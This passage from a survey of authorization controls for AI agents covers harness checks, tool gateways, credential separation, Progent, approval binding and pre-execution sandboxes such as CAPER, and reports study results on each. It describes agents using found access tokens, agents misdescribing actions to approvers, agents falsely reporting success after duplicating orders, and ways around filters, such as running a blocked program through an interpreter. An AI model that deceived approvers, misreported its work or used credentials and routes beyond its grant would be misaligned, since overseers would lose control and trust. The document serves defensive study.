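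In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word rules file on four coding agents with their permission prompts switched off. Dhuri gave the agents the rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file, then had them work on small programming projects and scored the results with tests the agents couldn't see. Three agents also faced four temptations: a forbidden route around a refused request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction, and advice to install an invented software package.

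Dhuri found no real bugs of the kinds checked for, with or without the file, so the file had no measurable effect on bugs. With the file, the share of hidden tests passed moved by less than 2.5 percentage points for three agents, but fell from 99.0% to 67.7% for Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent. One line of the file required a special key on any request that a caller might repeat, and another said to do exactly what each task asked. Codex required the key in places the tasks hadn't mentioned, and failed tests that didn't supply one. This was a defensible reading of a badly worded file, but the other three agents read it differently.

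The security evidence is more limited. For three of the temptations, Dhuri put a gate in front of the service. Agents attempted forbidden requests in five of the 90 runs with the gate, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked them all. All five runs used OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Similar requests reached the service in 7 of the 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate.

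Because of a mistake in Dhuri's script, the rules file never ran without the gate for these three temptations, so the study can't establish whether the file alone restrains an agent. With 15 runs per condition, Dhuri reached no verdict on any of the four temptations. One result hints that the file had some effect. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. With the file, no such token reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt. The title's claim is probably right, but the study's best support for it is how differently the agents read one page.

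### The program that runs the agent

The harness has the most information about the task. It holds Dana's request, the conversation so far and the details of each proposed call, and when it blocks a call, it can give the model a reason.

A harness can check much less once the agent uses a command line. The harness implements its own tools for reading and writing files, so it can check the path in each call. A shell command starts another program, and the harness can inspect only the text of the command. Zhong and colleagues attribute 77 of their 290 reports to policies that covered the built-in tools but not the shell, and 52 to filters that checked the wording of commands and missed their effects. Another 41 involved sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or left valuable files exposed. People write reports when something has gone wrong, so these counts don't show how often harnesses fail.

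Developers can also forget to connect a tool to the check. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) notes that when a check works by wrapping each tool, any tool left unwrapped goes unchecked, and that scanning software can't find every missing wrapper. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its own system, FORGE, which checks only the actions that pass through points its software monitors.

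*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined ten kinds of security setting in 40 harnesses, or 400 combinations. It confirmed that the setting existed in 205 combinations and was absent in 83, but could not determine whether it existed in the other 112. Of the 205 confirmed settings, 109 were off by default.

They then tested nine of the settings in six harnesses, all running the model GLM-5.2. The 23 coding tasks contained traps, such as maintenance notes that described a harmful step as a routine requirement. Across 2,500 trials, separate checks recorded whether the agent had done the work and whether the harm had occurred. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the result with the setting off, then on.

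| Setting | Harnesses compared | Harm checks that found harm (%) | Work checks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 6 | 29.2 → 95.6 | 77.1 → 95.4 |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1 → 0.8 | 90.9 → 66.4 |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3 → 0.8 | 69.8 → 35.8 |
| List of allowed commands | 6 | 98.1 → 50.0 | 99.2 → 97.7 |
| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 41.7 → 1.3 | 94.6 → 99.8 |
| Limits on external tools | 6 | 82.2 → 54.2 | 73.3 → 73.9 |
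| Limits on file paths | 4 | 95.0 → 46.9 | 81.6 → 81.9 |
| Distrust of project files | 5 | 75.3 → 40.3 | 100.0 → 80.0 |
| Filter for planted instructions | 1 | 26.7 → 23.3 | 85.0 → 83.1 |

Turning on automatic approval raised both figures because it removes a check. When it was off, a second language model reviewed the requests in place of a person, who might have done better or worse.

The list of forbidden commands did better than the list of allowed ones, but each setting had its own tasks and attacks, so the results aren't directly comparable and the difference doesn't necessarily contradict the principle of fail-safe defaults. In one trial with the harness Qwen Code, the list of allowed commands kept the agent from running an unauthorised program directly but permitted a general-purpose interpreter that could run the same program, because the check covered only a command's name and not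 what the command went on to do.

Limits on file paths worked in some harnesses and failed in others, a difference lost in the averages. They reduced harm from 40 of 40 checks to none in Codex CLI, and from 36 to none in gptme. In Claude Code, harm occurred in 39 of 40 checks with the limits on or off, and in Qwen Code it fell only from 37 to 36. Administrators therefore need to test what a "restrict paths" setting restricts. The filter for planted instructions barely helped in gptme, the only harness where Zhu and colleagues could compare it on and off, because it looks for explicit signs of injection and the traps resembled ordinary workflow steps.

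Protections also blocked legitimate tasks that needed the same capability as the attack. Network isolation stopped a malicious installation script from sending data out, but it also stopped the agent from downloading the package it had been asked to install. Treating project files as untrusted reduced completed work only because Gemini CLI would not start in any of the 40 trials.

### A gateway in front of the tools

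A gateway is a separate program between agents and their tools. Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a gateway called ARM. The agent sends its tool call to ARM, which applies a series of checks. If they all pass, ARM forwards the call, receives the result, records where the data came from, and returns the result to the agent. If any check fails, ARM blocks the call and records the denial.

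This arrangement lets the clinic apply one set of rules to every agent, whichever harness it uses. If the gateway runs on a different machine, the agent can't edit the gateway's rules. But the gateway receives only the agent's calls unless the harness also passes on what Dana asked for.

A gateway can check only the traffic that goes through it. *guardscope* (2026) lists the paths by which an agent's actions can reach the outside world and identifies which ones each design covers. A gateway checks calls to the tool servers behind it, but misses calls to a tool server that the harness starts on the same machine and talks to directly. An agent with open network access can also contact outside services without going through the gateway. Checks in the harness cover some of these paths but miss others, such as actions by programs that keep running after the tool call that started them ends. Every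 design that operates above the kernel, the core of the operating system, misses the same five paths.

A check can't stop an action that never reaches it, even if its rule is to deny everything. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) therefore recommends listing every path by which an agent can change anything outside its own boundary. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar exercise for each type of action, with tests to confirm that alternative paths fail. For an agent that can use the clinic's mail, this means checking whether it can also send messages through the command line or the browser.

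### Credential separation

One way to make such paths useless is credential separation, in which the agent never holds the credential for a service. To email a scan, for example, the agent sends the gateway a request without a credential. The gateway checks the request, adds the clinic's mail credential and forwards it to the mail service. If the agent connects to the mail service some other way, the service refuses the request because it carries no credential.

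The separation works only if the agent cannot reach another copy of the key. Dhuri's test software accidentally left keys for four AI companies' services in every agent's environment. One run printed all four, although no run used a key belonging to another agent's supplier. The tokens that OpenCode used were in project files. An organisation therefore has to search for old keys in files, settings and logs before it can rely on the gateway.

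Hiding the key doesn't limit what it can do. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) treats the credential and the policy as two separate limits, where an exchange with the service may happen only if it falls within both:

permitted exchanges = (what the credential allows) ∩ (what the policy allows)

If the gateway holds a powerful key and has a loose policy, it becomes the confused deputy and will carry out harmful requests for an agent that never sees the key. If it also uses one mail account for all staff, the mail service can't distinguish Dana from a radiologist. The gateway can avoid this by obtaining a narrow on-behalf-of credential for each job.

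### The service that owns the resource

The image archive can check requests itself, and those checks apply to every client, whether it is an approved agent, a forgotten script or Dana's browser. The archive's owner sets the rules, and neither the agent's supplier nor the person running the agent can switch them off. The archive also has the facts relevant to the checks, such as whose scan a file contains.

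However, each service has access only to its own part of the job. The archive can detect that the agent reads Mr Okafor's scan, but not where the agent sends it. The mail service can detect that a file is going to Dr Lind, but may not detect that it is a medical scan. The agent can therefore follow both services' rules and still make a disclosure that Mr Okafor never agreed to. Checks are even harder to place in outside services, because the clinic can't add a rule to a supplier's payment system unless the supplier offers one.

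### The operating system and the network

An operating system can restrict an agent's program and every program it starts, so its rules cover shell commands that a harness can't analyze. A network filter can refuse connections to addresses that aren't on an approved list. Both controls work without analyzing the command that caused the attempted access.

They also have little information about what an action means. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested a rule that checked a request's destination but not its content. On 22 constructed actions, the rule allowed all 14 legitimate ones and blocked all 6 prohibited ones. It also allowed the other two, which the researchers had built to show what the rule would miss. One of these sent sensitive text to a permitted address.

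Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what such restrictions cost. They tested 12 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three trials per task at each of three levels:

- **Open:** the agent had full administrator rights, open network access and a writable file system.
- **Ordinary user:** the agent lost its administrator rights.
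- **Strict:** the agent could also reach only a fixed list of network addresses and write only to a small workspace.

Under the strict policy, every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its costs rose by 167.3%, while Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its costs rose by 21.4%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbids. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

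Most of that loss was predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strict policy. For the 50 tasks where it did, average success moved from 73.8% to 71.8%, a change Davidovich and colleagues could not distinguish from noise. For the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, average success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before deploying an agent, an organisation could likewise run its usual procedures under the proposed restrictions to see which ones break.

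The agents rarely gave up. The share of runs they stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while more runs ended in timeouts or wrong answers. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks and found that almost all the extra work came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent couldn't download it. That workaround was legitimate, but the same persistence is dangerous if another route leads to an action nobody authorised. The agents had not been told about the policy and saw only ordinary errors when it blocked them. A harness can explain a refusal, which might save some of this work.

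The study measured the cost of restrictions and not whether they improved security. It doesn't support relaxing them, only budgeting for them.

Operating-system checks can also be more flexible than a fixed list. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It asks the user when the agent tries to open a file that no rule covers. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the user could still review the changes before accepting them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted users less. But YoloFS can't undo sending an email or reading a file, so those actions still need a decision beforehand.

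### Progent, a gate with rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between the harness and the tools, with rules that change with the task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the details of the call. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions listed in an email from Alice. The process is:

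1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a first policy. It permits one action, a search for emails from Alice with the right subject line.
2. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent messages on the user's Slack account. The policy-writing model proposes rules for reading email, looking up the account and posting to Slack. These add permissions, so they take effect only after approval.
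3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The policy-writing model proposes that messages may go only to that name. This removes permissions, so it takes effect at once.
4. The agent reads 20 recent emails, one of which contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the policy-writing model, it may propose a rule that permits sending email. That would add a permission, and the approver can refuse it.
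5. The agent tries to forward the inbox. No rule allows the call, so Progent blocks it and returns an explanation.
6. The agent posts the summary to Slack, which a rule allows.

Progent doesn't trust a model to judge whether a change adds permissions. If L(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ is automatic only when

L(P′) ⊆ L(P)

which means that the old policy already allowed everything the new one allows. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, can decide this by looking for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If there is none, the change is safe to apply. Shi and colleagues call the result "monotonic confinement": without approval, the set of allowed calls can only shrink.

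Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Fides, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful as before, and that only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent covers only tool calls, that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that text planted in a tool's result may cause an update that loosens the rules. The solver protects against the last problem as long as the approver is careful, but Progent can also be set to approve every expansion automatically, which removes this protection.

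The guarantee also depends on the first policy. If that policy is too broad, every later one can be too broad as well, and the solver won't detect the problem, because it compares policies only with one another and can't establish that any of them matches what the user meant. In step 2, the Slack rule named no recipient, so the agent could have posted to anyone until step 3 narrowed the rule.

### The Open Agent Passport and its test

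Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport, whose authorization function the first section described, doesn't adapt its policies to each task, but it leaves a better record than Progent. When an agent proposes a refund, for example, the harness pauses the call and sends it to the policy engine, which verifies the credential's signature. The refund policy requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and the engine denies the call if the amount is over the limit or the currency or code isn't on the approved list. It then signs a log entry with the agent, the tool, the details of the call, the decision and the time. A denial includes a reason that the harness can show to the user.

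All this took a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests to the company's servers, not counting network time from the client. A version that ran locally took 174 milliseconds because it started a separate Python process each time. Both delays are short compared with a tool call that lasts a second or more.

The gate in Uchibeke's banking contest made 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions. Attempts succeeded 74.6% of the time under the permissive policy and 0 out of 879 times under the restrictive one. Only the policy's strictness changed, so the contest can't show how much a gate adds to a model that has none.

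Participants also chose which level to attempt, so the two groups may have differed. Uchibeke, who built the system, acknowledges this. The paper describes the restrictive policy inconsistently, giving a limit of zero dollars but mentioning permitted transfers to listed recipients. The contest had five levels, and a bank would learn more from results at a middle level, where some payments were legitimate.

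Zero successes in 879 attempts doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)⁸⁷⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/879) ≈ 0.0034

The upper bound on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is about 0.34%, or one success in 294 attempts. The true bound is looser because one person's repeated attempts aren't independent. The bound applies mainly to attempts at persuasion, and the contest provides little evidence about attacks on the harness, which the specification assumes will always call the gate.

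The Passport also checks each call separately, so ten payments of $90 pass a limit of $100 per payment, even if nobody would have approved $900 in total. Uchibeke plans to add running totals in a later version.

### Should the resource make the decision?

There is a strong case for putting the decisive check at the resource. A check there covers every client, including ones the clinic's administrators have forgotten, doesn't depend on a harness the user can reconfigure, and uses current facts about the patient and staff. Zhong and colleagues similarly argue for attaching rules to file paths, because such a rule applies to any command that touches the path, so nobody has to list the commands.

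The reply is that a resource server can't know the user's task. Shi and colleagues give the example of a call to send an email, which is legitimate if the user asked the agent to email Alice an update but may be a leak if the user asked only for a summary of unread messages. The mail service receives an identical request in both cases. Its rule can either be loose enough for every task, which lets attacks through, or be written for one task, which blocks calls that other tasks need.

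The grant can carry some of that knowledge to the server. If the agent's token permits one email to Dr Lind with last week's scan attached, the mail service can enforce those limits without information about Dana's reasons for them. But someone has to write the limits for each task. Progent uses a language model to do this. FORGE requires a policy fixed in advance, and notes that a policy written by a model is not guaranteed to represent what the user wants.

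The checks can be divided according to the three kinds of permission. Consent and roles depend on the clinic's records, so the services that hold those records should check them. Delegated authority depends on what Dana asked for, so that check belongs in the harness or in a grant that the harness requests. The operating system and network should block any path that bypasses both the services and the harness.

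The clinic would still have to deal with the gap between the archive and the mail service. The simplest solution is for the archive to offer a single operation that sends a named scan to a named recipient, so that the agent no longer reads scans and attaches them to emails itself. Each request would contain the patient, the file and Dr Lind's address, and the archive could compare all three with the form that Mr Okafor signed.

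## Keeping an approval tied to the act that was approved

Suppose the archive offers that single operation, and Dana's screen shows the patient, the file and Dr Lind's address. Dana clicks "approve" at 2 p.m., and the email leaves at 2.20. In those twenty minutes the agent may replace the attachment with the March scan, or a colleague may edit the address book so that Dr Lind's name points to a different mailbox. The software may also reuse the approval on Thursday, or send the email twice because the mail server was slow to reply. In each case the log will contain a genuine approval from the right person, but it won't exactly match what the clinic did.

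*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and traces much of what they describe to four root causes, including authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever".

### Arguments that change after the approval

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten runtimes, the software that developers use to build and run agents. They could test eight approval mechanisms to see whether the action that ran had the arguments the approver had accepted. Three guaranteed this, and a fourth did unless something altered the saved session. In the other four, the arguments could change without a new approval. Two of those four recorded only "approve" and then ran whatever arguments the saved state contained when the agent resumed. These results apply to the default mechanisms, and developers can add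 the missing check.

The usual remedy is to approve a fingerprint of the exact request. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that uses one as follows:

1. The gateway writes the proposed call in a standard form, including the tool, every argument and the session, and computes its fingerprint.
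2. It generates a description of the call from that standard form and shows it on the approver's phone.
3. If the approver agrees, the phone signs a message that contains the fingerprint, an identifier for this approval and a random number that the gateway has never used before.
4. The gateway runs the call it stored in step 1. If the agent has submitted different arguments in the meantime, their fingerprint doesn't match and the gateway refuses.

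A simpler design, *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), saves the complete call when it asks for approval and later resumes from the saved copy. In *SUDP* (2026), a custodian keeps the password or key for a service and uses it only for the one operation the user authorised.

In scripted tests, changed arguments and reused approvals succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session and never when it covered a fingerprint, which is close to true by definition. The second step of the gateway's procedure matters because a fingerprint is meaningless to a person, so the approver relies on the description. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that described one action while requesting another. The deception succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description, and 3% when the approver saw the gateway's. The simulated approver was a program that compared the display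 with the task, so these figures don't predict what people would notice.

An approval should also expire and work only once. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* give an example with a lifetime of 15 minutes and a one-time number that the system marks as used. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues audited, an approved action could run twice if the software returned to an earlier saved state, because the approval had no number or expiry date of its own. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, treats an approval as used even if the tool reports a failure, since the call may have taken effect anyway.

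### A world that changes before the action

The arguments of an approved action can stay the same while the things they refer to change. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. A program checks a condition, then acts on the result after the condition has changed.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the fault in language-model agents. In 56 of 66 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, it found that an early step read something, such as a calendar, that a later step assumed hadn't changed. This counts opportunities for the fault, not actual harm. The paper's remedies, tested together on GPT-4o, reduced the share of runs containing the fault only from 12% to 8%. The most effective remedy merged the check and the action into a single tool, which shortened the gap between them from about 1.8 seconds to less than 0.1.

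Browser agents are especially exposed because web pages keep changing while the model is working out what to do. In an example from Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, a user tells an agent to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it. By the time the agent clicks "buy", the price is $700 and the button looks the same. If Bind(a, s) means the thing or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s, the fault occurs when

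Bind(a, state at check) ≠ Bind(a, state at use)

All ten open-source agents tested had the fault in some form. Agents that click at screen coordinates could hit an advertisement that had just moved under the pointer. Agents that select a button through the page's underlying structure often avoided that mistake, but they still bought at the wrong price because the price could change while the button stayed the same.

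Jiang and colleagues propose monitoring the page while the model plans and cancelling the action if anything relevant has changed. This reduces the gap in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to around a tenth of a second, but it could also cancel many harmless actions on pages with rotating advertisements. Only the seller can eliminate the gap, by accepting an order with a $600 limit and checking the price against that limit in the same step as the sale.

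At the clinic, the approval should cover the content of the scan and the full email address, since a file name or "Dr Lind" could later refer to a different file or person. Just before sending, the gateway should check that the address is still Dr Lind's and that Mr Okafor hasn't withdrawn. If either check fails, UT Austin advises preparing a new request rather than extending the old approval.

Someone has to decide which changes require a new approval. A new telephone number for Dr Lind, for example, shouldn't stop an email. A class exercise in the same slides describes a tool that is about to publish grades for 120 students when one score changes after approval. The approval covers the exact contents of the score file, so the tool would need a new approval for the whole file. A designer who found that excessive could have the tool ask for approval of each student's grade separately, but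 that would take 120 requests.

### When a precise policy becomes a vague credential

Authority can also grow when one system translates it for another. In the mail example from Zhou and Zhang, permission to send summary S to Alice becomes a "may send mail" credential, which also lets the agent write to Bob. Testing each component separately would not reveal the fault, because the fault is in the translation.

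To prevent this, every effect that the controls allow must lie within the approved policy. In symbols,

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects it permits. M(P) stands for the credentials and rules that implement the policy, and E(M(P)) for everything those controls let the agent do. The function α translates technical effects, such as a request to a mail server, into the policy's own terms, such as who receives what. In the example,

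⟦P⟧ = {S to Alice}
α(E(M(P))) = {S to Alice, S to Bob, the payroll to Alice, …}

The second set contains effects that the first doesn't, so the condition fails. A credential that permitted no mail at all would meet the condition, so the condition protects against excess authority but doesn't ensure that the credential is useful.

Software can check the condition only if the policy and the tool descriptions are simple enough to compare mechanically, α never leaves out an effect, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an "effect contract" that lists what it may read, send and change, and who may receive the data. Suppose an update makes the clinic's file converter upload every file to its manufacturer. The tool's name and arguments stay the same, so an approval based on them would still look valid. The contract would show the new disclosure only if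 someone had updated it to match the tool.

Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), a 2023 extension of OAuth, lets a credential carry more of the policy. The client sends the authorization server a structured description of what it wants to do, such as the amount and payee of a payment, instead of requesting a broad scope. The server can show the details to the user and attach them to the token. A request for the mail example could contain Alice's address and a fingerprint of S. The standard supplies only the format, so the mail service would have to define those fields and refuse messages that don't match them.

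European payment law has a similar requirement, called dynamic linking, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which governs how customers prove their identity when they pay. The chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires the payment provider to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the code that the provider accepts must correspond to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. Someone who steals a code for a €40 payment to a bookshop therefore can't use it to send €4,000 elsewhere.

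According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the regulation does not prescribe a technical solution. It allows one code for a batch of payments if the code is specific to the total and to the payees. Someone who submitted a question to the EBA noted that a batch file might list thousands of account numbers. A person is unlikely to read them all, even though one code can cover them.

The amount and payee cover most of what matters about a payment, but an email has a recipient, a subject, a body, attachments and perhaps copied recipients. Kodathala and colleagues found that a simulated approver who sometimes missed details let through 20% of attacks when shown only the payee and amount, and 6% when shown every argument. An agent's gate therefore needs a list of essential details for each kind of action, and should bind the approval to all the arguments even when it highlights only some.

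### One purchase, two agents

Dana asks for one label printer, and the orchestrating agent gives the job to two purchasing sub-agents so that they can search different shops. Each sub-agent is allowed to buy one printer. Neither has more authority than Dana gave, so the grants satisfy attenuation, but the clinic can still end up with two printers because each purchase passes its own check.

Zhou and Zhang's solution is a shared record of how much of the limit is left. Before it buys anything, a sub-agent must reserve the quantity it needs, and the record accepts the reservation only if

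bought + reserved + requested ≤ limit

| Event | Bought | Reserved | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana approves one printer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sub-agent A reserves one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sub-agent B asks for one and gets a refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The shop confirms A's order | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The record has to check the total and make the reservation in one atomic (indivisible) step. Otherwise A and B could both read "1 available" before either had reserved it, and both would buy. This is another time-of-check fault, in which one sub-agent's action makes the other's check out of date. The same record can enforce a spending limit.

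### Retries

Suppose sub-agent A places the order and the shop doesn't answer. The order may have been lost, or the shop may have accepted it and only the confirmation was lost. If A tries again, the clinic may get two printers, and if A gives up, the clinic may get none.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on this problem in simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. After a timeout, the six strongest models duplicated the first request in only 0.5% of cases when it had taken effect and a lookup would reveal it, because they checked before retrying. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing and tried again, and then both requests took effect.

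Li proves that checking before resending can't reliably prevent duplicates unless the agent knows how long a request may take. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within time T when its first request is lost, which means it must send a second one by then. Now suppose the first request is instead delayed by more than T + λ, where λ is the time before a new order appears in a lookup. Until the order appears, every lookup gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent sends the second request. Waiting longer helps only if the wait exceeds the delay. With widely varying delays, a policy of waiting an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of cases and took an average of 50 simulated minutes.

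A stable operation identifier, which programmers call an idempotency key, works much better. The agent's software gives the purchase an identifier and sends the same one with every attempt. The shop carries out at most one purchase per identifier and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li made all the simulated services accept such identifiers, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of slow requests that reused the original identifier caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the identifier off the first attempt or made up a new one for the second.

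Those mistakes are a reason to have the harness assign the identifier. Even that may not be enough, because Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the order or switching to another tool, and then nothing connects the second attempt with the first. If sub-agent A goes to a different shop, that shop has never received the identifier. The reservation still protects the clinic, as long as the record keeps the printer reserved until someone knows what happened to the first order. The agent's report is poor evidence of what happened, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

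### Revoking permission while an action is in progress

Dana might cancel the purchase while the first order is still unanswered. What this achieves depends on how far the order has gone:

| Stage | What revocation still prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent A has only reserved the printer | The order | Nothing, once the record releases the reservation |
| A has sent the order and the outcome is unknown | A retry | A possible order, which only the shop can cancel |
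| The shop has confirmed | Further orders | A purchase, which the clinic may be able to return |

The second stage is the awkward one, because the stable identifier prevents a second printer but may not reveal whether the shop accepted the first order. Somebody has to ask the shop. Zhou and Zhang recommend that, until it answers, the system keep a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the version of the grant the agent used. If Dana later approves another printer, the system can warn that one may already be on its way. The version number lets the gate refuse a delayed retry that relies on the cancelled grant.

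A refund can make up for buying an unwanted printer but not for sending a scan to the wrong person, so the clinic should put more effort into the final check before a disclosure than before a purchase.

### CAPER: running the command before approving it

A command can match its approval exactly and still do something the user didn't expect. In an experiment in *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), the user had approved one exact command, which saved changes to a software project with the label "wip". The project contained a script that ran automatically at every save and added all other modified files. In 9 of 20 runs, the save included a private edit that the user hadn't meant to include. Wang then tested an approval token tied to seven details, including the user, the agent, the tool and the arguments. It would have stopped only one of the nine, in which the agent had added something to the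 command. Wang planted the script, so the rate doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice, but scripts of this kind are common.

CAPER, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, introduced in October, deals with this problem by running the command first. It works on shell commands, as follows:

1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the agent's files and has no network access.
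2. It runs the command there, records what the command does, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of the files that changed, attempts to connect to the network, output, and any passwords or keys that the command read.
4. A language model receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether the effects fall within the task.
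5. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the changed files and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In CAPER, the approver accepts the result of a command that has already run. CAPER doesn't run the command again, so nothing can change between the check and the action.

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks, SABER and YoloFS-Ext. SABER has 682 software tasks in which careless or manipulated work causes harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task also has a harmless version with the same request and command, so blocking that version is always a mistake.

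| System | Harm on SABER (%) | Safely completed on SABER (%) | Harm on YoloFS-Ext (%) | Harmless twins blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 3.9 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | – |
| CAPER | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 45.5 | 6.9 | 2.0 |

The report of observed effects allowed the approving model to be both safe and permissive. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins because it couldn't distinguish a harmless tool from a harmful one. Giving it a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm to 3.9% but left the share of blocked twins at 61.8%. YoloFS, which leaves the agent to undo harmful changes afterwards, did no better on SABER than having no approval, partly because it can't undo sending a password.

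In two case studies, the user asked for the exact command that caused harm. In the first, the user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a supplied tool, which copied the files to the right place but also replaced the project's source code with a one-line comment. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. CAPER's report showed the overwritten file, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then read the deployment script and copied the files itself. In the second, a command for updating a database also deleted three tables. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the approver to block the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update script.

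The delay is modest. A decision took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added roughly half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The drop in completed work is larger, from 57.4% of SABER tasks safely completed with no approval to 48.6% with CAPER.

Wu and colleagues built YoloFS-Ext and corrected SABER's scoring, although CAPER also had the lowest rate of harm under the original scoring. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about CAPER. A program could run harmlessly while observed and cause harm later, and the approving model can misread the report. The method also can't cover actions that leave the container. The clinic could use CAPER to test a script that reorganises the image archive, but not to test sending Mr Okafor's scan, because that would require actually sending it.

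### Approving a plan or approving each call

Dana could approve each of the agent's tool calls, or approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out. The UT Austin slides recommend exact approvals that each bind one effect, "never a goal". Someone who approves a goal such as "fix the grades and notify everyone" hasn't evaluated the students, scores or recipients, because the agent identifies them later.

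But approving single calls has a weakness of its own, because each call may look harmless while the sequence doesn't. A plan shows the steps together, and it lets the approver object to the method. Someone who approves call by call may never learn that the agent could have converted a scan on the clinic's own computer instead of uploading it. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent should first look for an adequate plan that satisfies

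permissions the plan needs ⊆ permissions already granted

and request more only if it finds none.

Agents often can't complete a plan before reading any data, and the same is true of CaMeL's programs. A plan with gaps, such as "send the scan to the specialist", is close to being only a goal. It also matters how carefully people read either kind of request, and the evidence suggests that they approve most of what they see.

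A middle course that saves the user work is to approve a class of calls with explicit limits. In the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, a user who approves one call can also allow similar ones. The gateway fixes every argument except those it can bound, such as an amount up to a maximum, and never leaves the recipient open. The permission ends after a set number of uses, a total amount or a set time. In simulations where an agent tried to extend such a permission to a new recipient, allowing similar calls lowered the agent's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver usually read the details. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because one click now covered several later actions. The rates depend on how they programmed the approvers, but the direction of both effects is plausible.

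The better choice depends on what the step does. In UT Austin's slides, an agent can read files and make reversible local changes without asking, but it needs exact approval for emails, grades and deployments, and two people or an emergency procedure for destructive acts. Zhou and Zhang would also let the agent explore within limits before it proposes a plan. For Mr Okafor's scan, Dana could approve a plan to find the file, convert it on the clinic's computer and prepare an email to Dr Lind. Dana can't approve the email itself until the file and the address are on the screen, because the agent hasn't yet found out which of the two scans it will attach.

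## People as approvers: what approval prompts catch

Tying an approval to one exact request protects Mr Okafor only if Dana reads the file and address on the screen and notices when the attachment is the March scan. Researchers have begun to measure how often people notice such errors.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

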